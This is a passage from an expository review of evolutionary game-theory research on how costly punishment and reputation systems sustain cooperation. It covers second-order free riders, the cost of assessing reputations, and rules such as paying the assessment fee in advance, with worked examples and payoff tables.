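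A later experiment, *Civic Engagement as a Constraint on Corruption* (Kamei, Putterman and colleagues, 2024), came closer to that question. Players funded a public sector that lost half its money to corruption unless they did civic tasks. Each additional task saved less money than the one before, so players had less reason to help when others were already doing so. Letting players see and approve of one another's efforts raised civic engagement by about 40 per cent and significantly reduced corruption. The effect also appeared when the instructions left out terms such as "government" and "corruption".

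Corruption was built into the rules of this experiment, so there were no officials who could hide their actions or punish their critics. Players lost money if they didn't pay their taxes, but they faced no fine for neglecting civic tasks, so checking what happened to those taxes still depended on voluntary effort.

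## When punishers gain a better reputation

In the experiment on corruption, players did more civic work when others could see and approve of it. Punishers might benefit from an audience in the same way. If people treat them better afterwards, this reward may cover the full cost of punishing, and a second-order free rider who avoids that cost also misses the reward.

### Refusing help to people who did not contribute

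One way to avoid the cost of punishment is to use a punishment that saves the punisher a cost. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models this in two stages. First, each of a group's *n* members decides whether to contribute to a collective task. Contributing costs *C* and produces a benefit *B* for the others. The members then play a mutual aid game. In each period, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give that person *b* at a cost of *c*. The game continues after each period with probability *w*, so it lasts 1/(1 − *w*) periods on average.

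Everyone starts in good standing. Members who don't contribute to the task lose good standing for life. Contributors lose it if they fail to help a needy person in good standing, but regain it by helping somebody later.

Defectors neither contribute nor help. Cooperators contribute and help everyone. Shunners contribute but help only people in good standing. Cooperators and Shunners also fail to help by mistake with probability *e*. When nearly everyone is a Shunner, a Defector saves *C* but never receives help, so Defectors cannot invade if

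[(*n* − 1)/*n*] × [(1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)] × (*b* − *c*)(1 − *we*) > *C*.

The left side is what a Shunner gains from mutual aid. In Panchanathan and Boyd's example, groups have 100 members, *b* is 2, *c* is 1, *w* is 0.95 and *e* is 0.05. Mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average and is worth about 17.9 to each Shunner, so nobody gains by avoiding a contribution of 5. If it lasted only five periods on average, it would be worth about 4.5, and Defectors could invade.

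Shunners also do better than Cooperators, who leave the punishing to others. About one needy person in 20 is in bad standing because of a mistake. A Cooperator loses 1 by helping that person, while a Shunner refuses and stays in good standing, so Shunners earn about 0.05 more per period. Mistakes thus favour Shunners, although they put peer punishers at a disadvantage. But the group loses *b* − *c* whenever someone withholds help.

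The condition does not include the benefit *B*, so shunners could enforce a task that costs 5 and benefits nobody. Shunning, like the moralists' strategy, can therefore preserve harmful norms.

### Free and accurate reputations

Everyone in this model knows the whole history of everyone else in the group, including which failures to help were mistakes, and gets this information for free. Panchanathan and Boyd call the assumption of full knowledge essential, because indirect reciprocity cannot evolve when information is poor. They did not analyse what happens when people disagree about who did what, because the mathematics became intractable. Free information matters just as much. In their example, Shunners would earn less than Cooperators if keeping track of reputations reduced their payoff by more than about 0.05 per period.

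Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who contribute to the task but accept aid without giving any. In a simplified version of the model, cooperation broke down once such players entered. Under the original rules, however, they would lose their good standing the first time they refused to help. In the example, they could expect aid worth about 1.9 before the others cut them off, compared with the 17.9 that Shunners gain. The objection is therefore strongest where people judge one another only by their contributions to the task, or cannot see who refuses to help.

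The model also doesn't explain how people came to link mutual aid with collective tasks. Panchanathan and Boyd think mutual aid probably evolved first, among "Reciprocators" who help anyone who helps others and ignore contributions to collective tasks. A few Shunners in such a population refuse to help the Reciprocators because the Reciprocators have not contributed. The Reciprocators see this as a failure to help people in good standing, so they stop helping the Shunners.

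Rare Shunners can spread only if they interact mostly with one another. Let *r* measure how far people with the same strategy end up in the same groups, from 0 for random groups to 1 for complete separation. Leaving out mistakes, Shunners can invade a large group if roughly

*r*[*B* + (2*bw* − *c*)/(1 − *w*)] > *C* + (*wb* − *c*)/(1 − *w*).

With a task that costs 1 and produces 10, and 20 periods of mutual aid, *r* has to exceed about 0.29, but Boyd, Gintis and Bowles estimated it at 0.07 for foraging groups. Longer mutual aid makes shunning more stable once it is common but harder to introduce, because the first Shunners have more help to lose. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that chance or competition between groups could establish shunning, since Shunners would need to make up less than half the population to take over if the task benefits the group.

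### Punishing as a sign of trustworthiness

People who punish a stranger on somebody else's behalf lose something by doing so, but Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* that they may recover the loss because others trust them more. In their model, a Chooser decides whether to accept a Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy, meaning that they benefit from cooperating when trusted, and others are exploitative. Choosers cannot tell which Signallers are trustworthy, but they can see who punishes selfish behaviour.

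The signal works only if trustworthy people tend to lose less by punishing than others do. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why they might. First, the victim or a leader may reward someone who deters further harm, and people who depend on such rewards have more reason to be trustworthy. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation.

Suppose a Chooser who accepted everybody would gain 1 from trustworthy partners on average and lose 2 to exploitative ones, so accepting nobody would be better. But if 40 per cent of trustworthy people and only 10 per cent of exploitative people lose little by punishing, a Chooser who accepts only punishers gains 0.4 and loses 0.2. Choosers then do best to accept punishers and reject everyone else, which makes punishing worthwhile for those who lose little by it.

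Jordan and colleagues tested this online with about 1,200 pairs of people, each made up of a Signaller and a Chooser. In the first stage, a Helper chose whether to share money with a Recipient, and an unaffected Punisher could pay to punish a Helper who did not share. The Signaller played as the Punisher, as the Helper, or once in each role with different people. In the second stage, the Chooser could send money to the Signaller. The experimenters tripled it, and the Signaller decided how much to return. Choosers could base the amount they sent on what the Signaller had done in the first stage, and Signallers knew this.

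| | Could only punish | Could punish and help | Could only help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Signallers who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points | – |
| Extra returned by punishers | 8 points | none | – |
| Extra sent to helpers | – | 37 points | 39 points |
| Extra returned by helpers | – | 22 points | 25 points |

The extra amounts are percentage-point differences from Signallers who did not punish or did not help. When Signallers could only punish, Choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. When Signallers could also help, punishing was a weak sign of trustworthiness, and fewer of them punished.

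Choosers might have given punishers more out of fear rather than trust, so Jordan and colleagues ran a second experiment. In one version, the second stage was an ultimatum game, in which the Signaller could reject a low offer at a cost. Choosers who expected punishers to retaliate should have offered them much more than non-punishers, but they offered only 3 points more, compared with 16 points more in the trust game.

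The condition in which people could both punish and help matters most for second-order free riding. Cooperators who never punish still contribute, and observers who see their contributions already have better evidence of their character than punishment would provide. Punishment should therefore improve a reputation most when observers have little other evidence. This might also explain why participants in Kiyonari and Barclay's experiments approved of punishers no more than of non-punishers.

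Other ways of reacting to an offence may earn more trust than punishment. In *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021) found across 24 studies with 21,296 people that observers preferred people who compensated the victim to those who punished the offender. Even observers inclined to punish had this preference. Someone who wants a good reputation may therefore choose to compensate the victim, which does not itself make the offender worse off.

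### Punishing as a warning

A reputation for punishing can also benefit punishers by making others more careful. *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012) models a donation game in which the recipient can respond to the donor's choice by paying *γ* to reduce the donor's payoff by *β*. Recipients may punish only refusals, only help, both or neither. Some donors always help, and some always refuse. Others are opportunists, who help recipients known to punish only refusals and refuse all others whose habits they know. Opportunists differ in how they treat recipients they know nothing about.

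Donors know the recipient's habits with probability *λ*. Suppose a recipient who punishes refusals meets opportunists who refuse to help strangers. With probability *λ* the donor knows about the punishment and helps, which is worth *b*. Otherwise the donor refuses, and the recipient pays *γ* to punish. In a large population, punishing refusals therefore pays when *λb* > (1 − *λ*)*γ*, or

*λ* > *γ*/(*γ* + *b*).

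With a benefit of 4 and a punishment cost of 1, donors need to know the recipient's habits only 20 per cent of the time. In simulations of 80 players with these values, hardly anyone helped when recipients were anonymous. When donors knew the recipient's habits 30 per cent of the time, recipients soon began to punish refusals, and most donors began to cooperate. This happened even if nobody punished refusals at the start, because opportunists could spread by drift and then give recipients a reason to punish.

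The second-order free-rider problem does not arise here because the punisher gets the benefit of deterrence. An opportunist who helps one recipient out of fear still refuses the next, so a recipient who never punishes gains nothing from the punishers' reputation. In a public goods game, by contrast, a contribution made out of fear of one punisher benefits everyone. Hilbe and Traulsen found that punishment can still evolve in such games, but donors must be better informed in larger groups. They suggest this may be why large societies rely on central institutions to punish.

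Retaliation increases a punisher's losses but does not necessarily rule out punishment. If every punished donor retaliated with equal force, the punisher in the example would lose 3 per punishment instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 20 to 43 per cent.

Recipients in the two-player model punish only people who refused to help them. The model therefore better explains why people defend themselves than why they punish offences against strangers. It also assumes that punishers want others to know what they have done, but Hilbe and Traulsen cite a 2011 study by Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski which found that people hide severe punishment when they want others to choose them as partners.

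### Defectors who punish cooperators

If punishing others is profitable in itself, people may have as much reason to punish cooperators as defectors. Researchers call the punishment of cooperators antisocial punishment, and experiments in many countries have found it. Most of the models described so far exclude it by assuming that punishers target only defectors and people who fail to support punishment.

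Hilbe and Traulsen explain that antisocial punishment can appear when recipients are anonymous and donors never help. A recipient who would punish helpers then never has to do so, so the habit doesn't lower the recipient's payoff and can spread by drift. Once donors know recipients' habits, opportunists refuse to help anyone who punishes help. Antisocial punishers then lose the benefit of help, *b*, and should disappear. Hilbe and Traulsen therefore question Boyd and Richerson's conclusion that punishment can stabilise any behaviour. People who can choose which acts to punish, and whose choice becomes known, do better by punishing acts that harm them.

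This argument is weaker when donors cannot tell who punishes whom, as in many experiments. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, studied players in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. Antisocial punishment damaged cooperation in an ordinary public goods game. In a second game, where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, players punished less, and the option to punish raised both contributions and earnings. The harm from antisocial punishment therefore depends on the task as well as on the culture.

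Antisocial punishment also has second-order free riders, namely defectors who do not punish cooperators. In *Second-order free-riding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc found that, in a model with fixed neighbours, these free riders can form a layer around cooperators who punish and protect them from antisocial punishers.

### Paying to punish or refusing to help

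Even if a good reputation repays punishers for their costs, their group may do better by refusing to help defectors instead. *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) compares these two responses to defectors. In its model, a donor can help, refuse, or pay *γ* to make the recipient lose *β*. Everyone agrees on who is good, but each new reputation is wrong with probability *μ*.

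Ohtsuki and colleagues examined 64 assessment rules and nine action rules, which gives 576 combinations. Only two action rules could sustain cooperation. Both involve helping good recipients, but donors following one refuse bad recipients, while donors following the other punish them. Refusing is evolutionarily stable under a suitable assessment rule if 1 − 2*μ* > *c*/*b*. Punishing is stable if

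1 − 2*μ* > max(*c*, *γ*)/(*b* + *β*).

A donor who is supposed to punish a bad recipient but does nothing gets a bad reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* gives a general test of whether this is enough to prevent second-order free riding. Punishing pays better than doing nothing if

(*g*ₚ − *g*ₙ)*V* > *γ*,

where *g*ₚ and *g*ₙ are the probabilities of getting a good reputation after punishing and after doing nothing, and *V* is how much more a person with a good reputation earns over time. When people help good recipients and punish bad ones, *V* is usually *b* + *β*. Suppose *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *γ* = 0.5 and *β* = 2, and one reputation in ten is wrong. A donor who does nothing saves 0.5 but expects to lose 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

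The second-order problem disappears, but the group still pays for punishment. If each person acts once as donor and once as recipient, average earnings are

refusing: (1 − *μ*)(*b* − *c*)

punishing: (1 − *μ*)(*b* − *c*) − *μ*(*γ* + *β*).

With one reputation in ten wrong, people earn 0.9 on average by refusing bad recipients and 0.65 by punishing them. Refusing remains stable until a quarter of reputations are wrong. Above that, only punishing can sustain cooperation, but once more than about 29 per cent are wrong, the group would earn more if nobody helped or punished. Between these two error rates, punishing earns people at most about 0.125 on average. If the fine were 2.5 instead of 2, this range would disappear.

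Inefficient punishment can still persist because it is stable once everyone practises it. When Ohtsuki and colleagues let people move between a group that punished and one that refused help, the more efficient rule soon prevailed. They also cite an experiment by Rockenbach and Milinski in which players punished less when a later round let them help one another or refuse to.

### When defection is hard to detect

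The errors in that model are as likely to give a cooperator a bad reputation as to give a defector a good one. In practice, defectors have a reason to hide what they do. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, added this to the model by letting others mistake defection for cooperation. If they recognise it with probability *ξ*, refusing bad recipients is stable when

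(1 − 2*μ*)*ξb* > *c*.

Punishing them requires (1 − 2*μ*)*ξ*(*b* + *β*) > *c*, and the fine must also be worth its cost to the punisher.

With the same payoffs as before, and only 1 per cent of reputations wrong for other reasons, refusing works if people recognise at least 51 per cent of defections, and punishing works if they recognise at least about 26 per cent. Between these values, punishment is the most efficient stable option, and people earn about 0.965 on average, almost as much as they would with no errors. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' example, people earned 0.125 when punishment was most useful.

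Random errors and undetected defections both make defection harder to deter, but only random errors give many innocent people a bad reputation, which leads others to fine them. An undetected defector keeps a good reputation, so nobody pays to fine them. A large penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, as it does when inspectors rarely check train tickets.

Second-order free riders cannot protect their reputations in the same way. Under the assessment rule that works most widely, a player who meets a bad recipient can keep a good reputation only by punishing. Doing nothing earns a bad reputation, even if observers mistake the inaction for help. This assumes that observers always recognise punishment and agree on who deserves it.

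*Exact conditions*, a paper from 2025, extends the analysis to rules that also take account of the donor's own reputation. When errors are very rare, it finds six classes of rules that sustain cooperation in a game where people can punish. Under the strictest, refusing help is sufficient whenever *b* exceeds *c*, so punishment adds little. Punishment matters more under a lenient rule that lets people in bad standing restore their reputation without helping anyone. If others merely refuse them help, cooperation requires *b* > 2*c*. If others punish them, it requires

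*b* + *β* > max(2*c*, *c* + *γ*).

For example, with a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 1, the lenient rule is not stable on its own, but adding a fine of 1 that costs the punisher 0.5 makes it stable. In two of the six classes, people in bad standing regain their reputation by paying the cost of punishing when they meet someone in good standing. The paper interprets this as an apology.

### Whether observers come to value punishers

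All of these results assume the assessment rule, so they show that punishing benefits the punisher when observers approve of it, but not why observers would approve. Ozaki and Ihara (2025) studied both questions. In their first model, people meet in threes, as donor, recipient and potential punisher. The model uses a form of image scoring in which punishing someone who refuses to help a good recipient also earns a good reputation.

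In one example, helping costs 10 and gives the recipient 15, and punishing costs 10 and takes 20 from the offender. Discriminators who never punish must make up 89 per cent of the population before they do better than defectors, while those who punish need only about 48 per cent. Punishers also recover a lost reputation more easily, because they can do it by punishing as well as by helping.

The second model lets observers' attitudes evolve. Each of 100 simulated individuals has a threshold for how good a recipient's reputation must be to deserve help. Some also punish, and some count punishment in a person's favour when deciding whom to help. One act of punishment improves a person's reputation with these observers ten times as much as one act of help.

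In Ozaki and Ihara's model, the option to punish made cooperation only slightly more common over 100,000 generations if observers ignored punishment, but much more common if they could come to value it. Observers benefited from valuing punishers because frequent punishers also tended to be generous helpers, so observers who favoured them directed their help towards cooperative people. This supports Jordan and colleagues' explanation, although Ozaki and Ihara chose how much punishment counted towards reputation.

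The effect occurred mainly while cooperation was spreading. The population became cooperative sooner but did not stay cooperative longer. Ozaki and Ihara suggest that punishment is most informative when people vary widely in how willing they are to help. Once nearly everyone helps, observers learn little about a person's character from it, but fines for honest mistakes still reduce earnings.

A population in which some people always defect might avoid this. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) models reciprocators who help somebody after receiving help, and otherwise help people with good reputations and punish those with bad ones. These reciprocators can coexist with defectors. If *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, reciprocators who do not punish settle at two thirds of the population. Punishment raises their share, and if it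 takes little enough from the punisher and is effective enough, it also raises average earnings.

The remaining defectors help keep second-order free riders out. Unconditional cooperators get a bad reputation for helping defectors, so they become targets for punishment too. Without defectors, nobody could tell these cooperators from reciprocators. In the basic model of peer punishment, occasional defectors had the opposite effect.

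Sasaki and Uchida leave out errors in reputation but consider the effort of keeping track of other people. If reciprocators stop passing on the help they receive and rely on reputation and punishment alone, even a small effort of this kind allows unconditional cooperators to replace them.

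## How players who avoid the cost of assessment undermine reputation

In most of the reputation models described so far, every player knows everyone else's standing for free. In 2013 Suzuki and Kimura studied a model in which reputations stay up to date only if someone pays to update them. They proved that never paying is then the most profitable choice under any assessment rule, however small the cost.

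### Why never assessing pays best

The proof concerns an infinite population in which players meet a new partner every round and decide whether to help. An observer sees each decision and can pay *k* to judge it and spread the result. A player's strategy therefore consists of *p*, how the player treats good and bad partners, and *q*, the probability that the player assesses others when observing.

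Suppose a player is in good standing with probability *G*, and the assessment rule would count the player's next act as good with probability *A*. If observers assess a share *Q* of all acts, the player's chance of being in good standing after the round is

*QA* + (1 − *Q*)*G*.

*A* depends on how the player treats partners, and *Q* depends on how willing the whole population is to assess. The player's own *q* does not appear, because in a very large population one person's assessing makes no difference to *Q*. Everyone starts in good standing, so two players who treat their partners in the same way have the same chance of a good reputation in every later round, even if one of them always assesses and the other never does. They receive the same help and give the same help. Their payoffs per round are

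*π*(*p*, *q*) = *π*₀(*p*) − *kq*,

where *π*₀ is what a player earns from giving and receiving help. For any *p*, this is highest when *q* is zero. The ratio of *b* to *c* affects only *π*₀, and so does the assessment rule, so neither can change the result. Suzuki and Kimura showed that it also holds when players take their own reputation into account in deciding whom to help.

Selection therefore removes assessors even while their assessments protect everyone. With fewer assessors, bad conduct takes longer to damage a reputation. Suppose that *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, that each player gives and receives once per round, and that a generation lasts ten rounds. A lone defector among discriminators keeps a good reputation until somebody assesses one of its refusals to help. If observers assess every act, the defector earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while discriminators who don't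 assess earn 20 in total. If observers assess only 9 per cent of acts, the defector can expect to earn about 20.4, more than those discriminators. Once nobody assesses, everyone keeps a good reputation, so discriminators go on helping defectors.

Peer punishers similarly do worse than cooperators who do not punish, but the punishers' costs fall as defection becomes rarer. Assessors have to watch everybody, including people who behaved well, so their costs do not fall as good conduct becomes more common.

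### A cost of one per cent

The proof assumes an infinite population and only two levels of reputation. Suzuki and Kimura therefore also simulated 200 players with reputation scores from −5 to 5. In each round, the computer picked a donor, a recipient and an observer at random. Donors helped anyone whose score reached their personal threshold, but failed to by mistake 5 per cent of the time. The observer could then pay to raise or lower the donor's score by one point, following image scoring, simple standing or stern judging. At the end of each generation, players with higher earnings were more likely to leave offspring, who inherited their threshold and willingness to assess, with occasional mutations.

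When assessment had no cost, cooperation evolved under all three rules, and it was more common when the cost of helping was low and when each generation lasted longer. When assessment cost either 1 or 10 per cent of the benefit of being helped, cooperation did not evolve under any of the rules. These results are averages over 200 runs for each setting, measured after 1,000 generations, so a few unlucky runs cannot explain them.

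Cooperation also failed when Suzuki and Kimura had the recipient, rather than a bystander, report what the donor did. A recipient has little more reason than a bystander to report a refusal, because the recipient has already gone without help, and in a large population almost all of any future benefit from the report goes to other people.

### Observing the observers

The proof depends on nobody judging players by whether they assess others. Suzuki and Kimura removed this condition by adding a second-order observer, who watches the first observer. The second-order observer can give up some payoff to raise the first observer's own score by one point if the first observer has updated the donor's score, or to lower it if not. A player who fails to assess others can then lose future help.

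Cooperation evolved in this version only if second-order observation was costless. When it was costly, second-order observers who skipped it earned more than those who did it, again because nobody was watching them. The first observers then no longer risked their reputations by not assessing, so they stopped too. A third level of observers would face the same problem, as in the regress of punishing people who do not punish.

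Suzuki and Kimura mention several ways assessment might survive outside their model. People in a small enough population can see for themselves how others behave and do not need to spread reputations. Assessors might also be concentrated in certain groups, which could then outcompete groups without them, or they might interact only with their neighbours and form clusters. Both conditions can protect peer punishers, but Suzuki and Kimura did not test whether they protect assessors.

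### Paying and evading discriminators

In 2016 Sasaki and colleagues restated the problem more simply, using the paying and evading discriminators from the earlier example. A single system records everyone's reputation, and only paying discriminators contribute *k* to its upkeep. The population also contains unconditional cooperators and defectors.

Let *x* be the share of unconditional cooperators, *d* the share of discriminators of both kinds and *e* the probability that somebody who means to help fails to do so. A player who is in good standing with probability *s* receives on average

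(1 − *e*)*b*(*x* + *sd*),

because cooperators help everybody and discriminators help only people in good standing. If *g* is the share of the whole population in good standing, the players' costs are

paying discriminator: (1 − *e*)*cg* + *k*

evading discriminator: (1 − *e*)*cg*

unconditional cooperator: (1 − *e*)*c*

defector: 0.

Paying and evading discriminators have the same *s* under any assessment rule, so evaders earn *k* more, whatever the mix of strategies in the population.

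If there are only these two strategies, the replicator dynamics reduce the payers' share from 90 to 10 per cent in about 4.4/*k* units of time. With *k* at 0.03, which is 1 per cent of a benefit of 3, this takes about 146 units. Peer punishers who fined only honest mistakes took 183 units in the earlier example, so both declines can be similarly slow. But payers lose *k* every round, even if nobody makes a mistake.

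Sasaki and colleagues went on to study a version in which players pay in advance, so that others can tell payers from evaders.

### Players who help everyone

An unconditional cooperator also avoids paying *k*, but it helps people in bad standing, which costs *c* each time. Discriminators save this *c* by refusing to help them. Whether assessment is worthwhile depends partly on whether these savings cover *k*.

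Under simple standing, cooperators and discriminators have equally good reputations. Both fall into bad standing only when they fail to help a good recipient by mistake, so they receive the same help. It follows from the costs above that the cooperator earns more than the paying discriminator when

*k* > (1 − *e*)*c*(1 − *g*).

The right-hand side is what a discriminator saves by refusing bad recipients. This saving is very small in a population of discriminators, because the only people in bad standing are those who recently failed to help by mistake, so *g* is 1/(1 + *e*). With *c* = 1 and a 1 per cent error rate, the discriminator saves about 0.0098 per round. If assessment costs more than that, a discriminator who pays for it does worse than someone who helps everybody without looking.

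Stern judging is harder on cooperators, because helping someone in bad standing gives them a bad reputation. In the same population, this raises the threshold to

*k* > (1 − *e*)(1 − *g*)[*c* + (1 − *e*)*b*].

With *b* = 3, the cost of assessment now has to exceed about 0.039 before unconditional cooperators do better than discriminators. This threshold is four times as high as under simple standing, but still only 1.3 per cent of the benefit of being helped. Under image scoring, discriminators lose their good reputation whenever they refuse to help, so unconditional cooperators can do better than them even if assessment is free.

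The table shows what a rare player of each kind would earn per round among paying discriminators if *k* were 0.03 and the other values were unchanged.

| | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Evading discriminator | 1.960 | 1.960 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.951 | 1.921 |
| Paying discriminator | 1.930 | 1.930 |
| Defector | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The reputation system serves its main purpose under both rules, since defectors earn almost nothing. At this assessment cost, stern judging also keeps out unconditional cooperators. It does not exclude discriminators who evade the cost, and they earn the most under both rules.

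Discriminators do better relative to cooperators when there are more defectors to refuse. Under simple standing, an assessment cost of 0.03 is worthwhile once about 2 per cent of players are defectors. If a tenth are defectors, a discriminator saves about 0.097 per round. But defectors cannot invade while discriminators are common, so discriminators keep out the players who would make assessment worthwhile. Cooperators can then spread until discriminators make up only about a third of the population, at which point defectors can invade.

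### When opinions are private

Evading discriminators exist in these models only because reputations are shared. If opinions are private, a player who does not assess others has no opinions to act on. The monitors' fee in Nakamura and Dieckmann's model has a similar effect, because a player who does not pay it does not receive the monitors' judgements.

Private records remove one kind of second-order free rider but not the other. An observer who keeps one gets the whole benefit of knowing whom to refuse. But refusing defectors also deters defection, which benefits everyone, including unconditional cooperators, who do not contribute to the deterrence.

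When opinions are private, people who see the same act can also disagree about whether it was justified. Nakamura and Dieckmann describe how this disagreement spreads between two monitors who both use stern judging. Suppose the first monitor considers Ann good and the second considers her bad. Ben consults the first monitor and helps Ann. The first monitor approves of Ben for helping a good person, but the second disapproves of him for helping a bad one, so they now disagree about Ben as well as Ann. They will then disagree about anyone who later helps Ben or refuses to help him.

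Simple standing limits the damage because it counts helping anybody as good. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports that rules that count helping a bad person as good stop disagreements from spreading, but are also lenient toward unconditional cooperators. A population with private opinions therefore has reason to use the more lenient rules, even though they do the least to discourage people from giving up judging.

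### Careless assessors

Players can also save effort by judging others less carefully. Someone who half-listens to gossip, or never asks why a neighbour refused to help, still forms opinions about other people, but those opinions are more often wrong. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, studied whether such people do worse than careful ones.

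The simulation had 100 players, each with private opinions and a fixed error rate between zero and one half. A player with an error rate of one half judges others at random. The players used one of the "leading eight", a set of assessment rules, including simple standing and stern judging, that keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same opinions.

Under simple standing, a player with error rate *ε* regards roughly 3/4 − *ε*/2 of the others as good. A perfectly careful player therefore helps about 75 per cent of the people they meet, and a player who judges others by tossing a coin helps 50 per cent. Careless players give up less because they help less often, while their error rate affects the help they receive much less than the help they give. Le and Baek found that simple standing did not penalise them heavily.

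A rule called judging penalised carelessness most clearly. It resembles stern judging, except that a person in bad standing can recover only by helping someone good. Under this rule, the most careful players come to regard nearly everyone as bad and help hardly anybody, so careless players lose money by helping more often than careful ones. Judging also produces the least cooperation of the eight rules when opinions are private, so it protects careful assessment in a population that gains little from that assessment.

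The mixture of error rates in this study was extreme, since many players were barely better than chance. Le and Baek (2025), in *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness*, then asked whether a single careless player could do well among people who were all equally careful. Under simple standing, the answer depends on how careful the others are. If *r* is *c*/*b*, more careless players cannot invade as long as everyone else's error rate is below

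*ε*\* = (3 − 2*r* − √(1 + 4*r* − 4*r*²))/4.

The threshold is about 15 per cent when the cost of helping is half the recipient's benefit, and about 24 per cent when the cost is a third of the benefit.

In a careful population, the careless newcomer often refuses to help people whom everybody else considers good, and so gets a bad reputation. In a careless population, the others are less able to tell the difference, so they give the newcomer almost as much help as they give one another, although the newcomer gives less in return. The table shows this for *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. Its last row applies the same equations to a player who helps everybody.

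| | Others are wrong 5% of the time | Others are wrong 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary member of the population | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| A player who judges by coin toss | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A player who helps everybody | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the careless population, the coin-tosser earns the most. If coin-tossers spread, the average error rate rises further above the threshold, and Le and Baek expect a series of such invasions to destroy the norm from within. In the careful population, coin-tossers have no advantage over discriminators, but players who help everybody do. A reputation for helping is worth more there than what a discriminator saves by refusing to help people, many of whom others consider good.

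These payoffs do not include a cost of assessment. In the careful population, an ordinary member earns about 0.15 more per round than the coin-tosser, so judging carefully would stop being worthwhile if it cost more than that. The incentive is still much stronger than in a system with shared reputations, where a player who stops contributing loses nothing.

Le and Baek also examined three other rules. Under image scoring and stern judging, private opinions became so unreliable that players considered everybody good about half the time, and carelessness did not affect a player's earnings. Careless players always did worse under a rule that gives a bad reputation to anyone who either helps or refuses a bad person. But even with an error rate of only 5 per cent, players following that rule regard only about 5 per cent of the population as good. Like judging, it puts careless players at a disadvantage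 but prevents most cooperation.

### Living with cooperators who never judge

If lenient rules cannot keep unconditional cooperators out, it matters how much harm they do. In *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, Okada examined populations of unconditional cooperators, defectors and discriminators with private opinions. An assessment rule in this model specifies how an observer updates a donor's label after seeing the donor help or refuse a good or a bad recipient. In each of these four cases, the observer can label the donor good, label the donor bad, keep the current label or reverse it, which makes 256 possible rules.

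When the benefit of being helped was only 1.2 times the cost of helping, two of the 256 rules could sustain cooperation. One is simple standing, and the other differs from it only in leaving a donor's label unchanged when the donor helps a bad recipient. Stern judging sustained cooperation only when players shared their opinions.

Discriminators under such a rule cannot keep unconditional cooperators from invading, because a discriminator who refuses to help someone others consider good gets a bad reputation, and a cooperator never takes that risk. But discriminators can also invade a population of cooperators. Mistakes always leave a few people there in bad standing, and a rare discriminator gets a higher payoff by refusing to help them and seldom meets another discriminator who might object. The population therefore settles into a mixture of the two strategies. Enough discriminators remain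 to make defection unprofitable, so the cooperators do no harm by leaving the judging to others.

Okada found another group of rules that avoid the problem. An observer who sees somebody refuse to help a good person leaves the refuser's label unchanged, on the assumption that a good donor may have had a reason. Unconditional cooperators do not displace discriminators under these rules. However, the rules work only when the benefit is at least about twice the cost, and they need a more favourable starting mixture of strategies.

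The peaceful mixture depends heavily on Okada's assumption that discriminators form their opinions at no cost. Suppose players use simple standing, *b* is 3, *c* is 1, and people make mistakes 1 per cent of the time both in helping and in judging. Payoffs then balance when about 35.6 per cent of players are discriminators, and keeping defectors out requires about 35.4 per cent. If forming opinions lowered discriminators' payoff by 0.001 per round, a thirtieth of 1 per cent of the benefit, they would settle at about 34 per cent, and defectors could invade. The cooperators who never judge would then no longer be harmless, though cooperation need not collapse, because judging people becomes more worthwhile when there are defectors.

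## Rules that keep assessors paying, or let them assess less

Discriminators who evade the cost of assessment earn more than those who pay it because other players treat the two alike. One way to remove this advantage is to let everyone see who pays for assessment, or who reports on others, and to help only those people. Assessing fewer acts also reduces the advantage.

### Paying before the game starts

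Sasaki and colleagues' remedy borrows the idea of paying in advance from pool punishment. In each round, players first choose whether to pay the assessment fee, *k*, into a central account, and the system labels those who pay "nice" and everyone else "nasty". They then play the donation game, in which discriminators help only recipients who are both nice and in good standing. Evading discriminators don't pay the fee but still use the labels, so they too refuse to help other non-payers.

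Suppose everyone pays, and let *g* again be the share of players in good standing and *e* the probability of failing to help by mistake. A payer ends a round in good standing after successfully helping a good recipient, which has probability (1 − *e*)*g*, or after refusing a bad one, which has probability 1 − *g*. Therefore

*g* = (1 − *e*)*g* + (1 − *g*),

which gives *g* = 1/(1 + *e*). Each payer both gives and receives help with probability (1 − *e*)*g* and always pays *k*. A rare defector gives nothing and, having refused the fee, receives nothing. Payers therefore earn more than defectors if

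(1 − *e*)(*b* − *c*)/(1 + *e*) > *k*.

The condition is the same under simple standing and stern judging. The two rules differ only in how they judge helping a bad recipient, and payers never do that.

In Sasaki and colleagues' example, *b* is 1.5, *c* is 1, *e* is 0.01 and *k* is 0.3, so the left side of the condition is 0.49, which is more than the fee. The table shows what a rare player of each kind would earn per round in a population of payers under simple standing, with and without the new rule.

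| | Discriminators ignore who has paid | Discriminators refuse non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Paying discriminator | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Evading discriminator | 0.490 | −0.980 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.480 | −0.990 |
| Defector | 0.015 | 0 |

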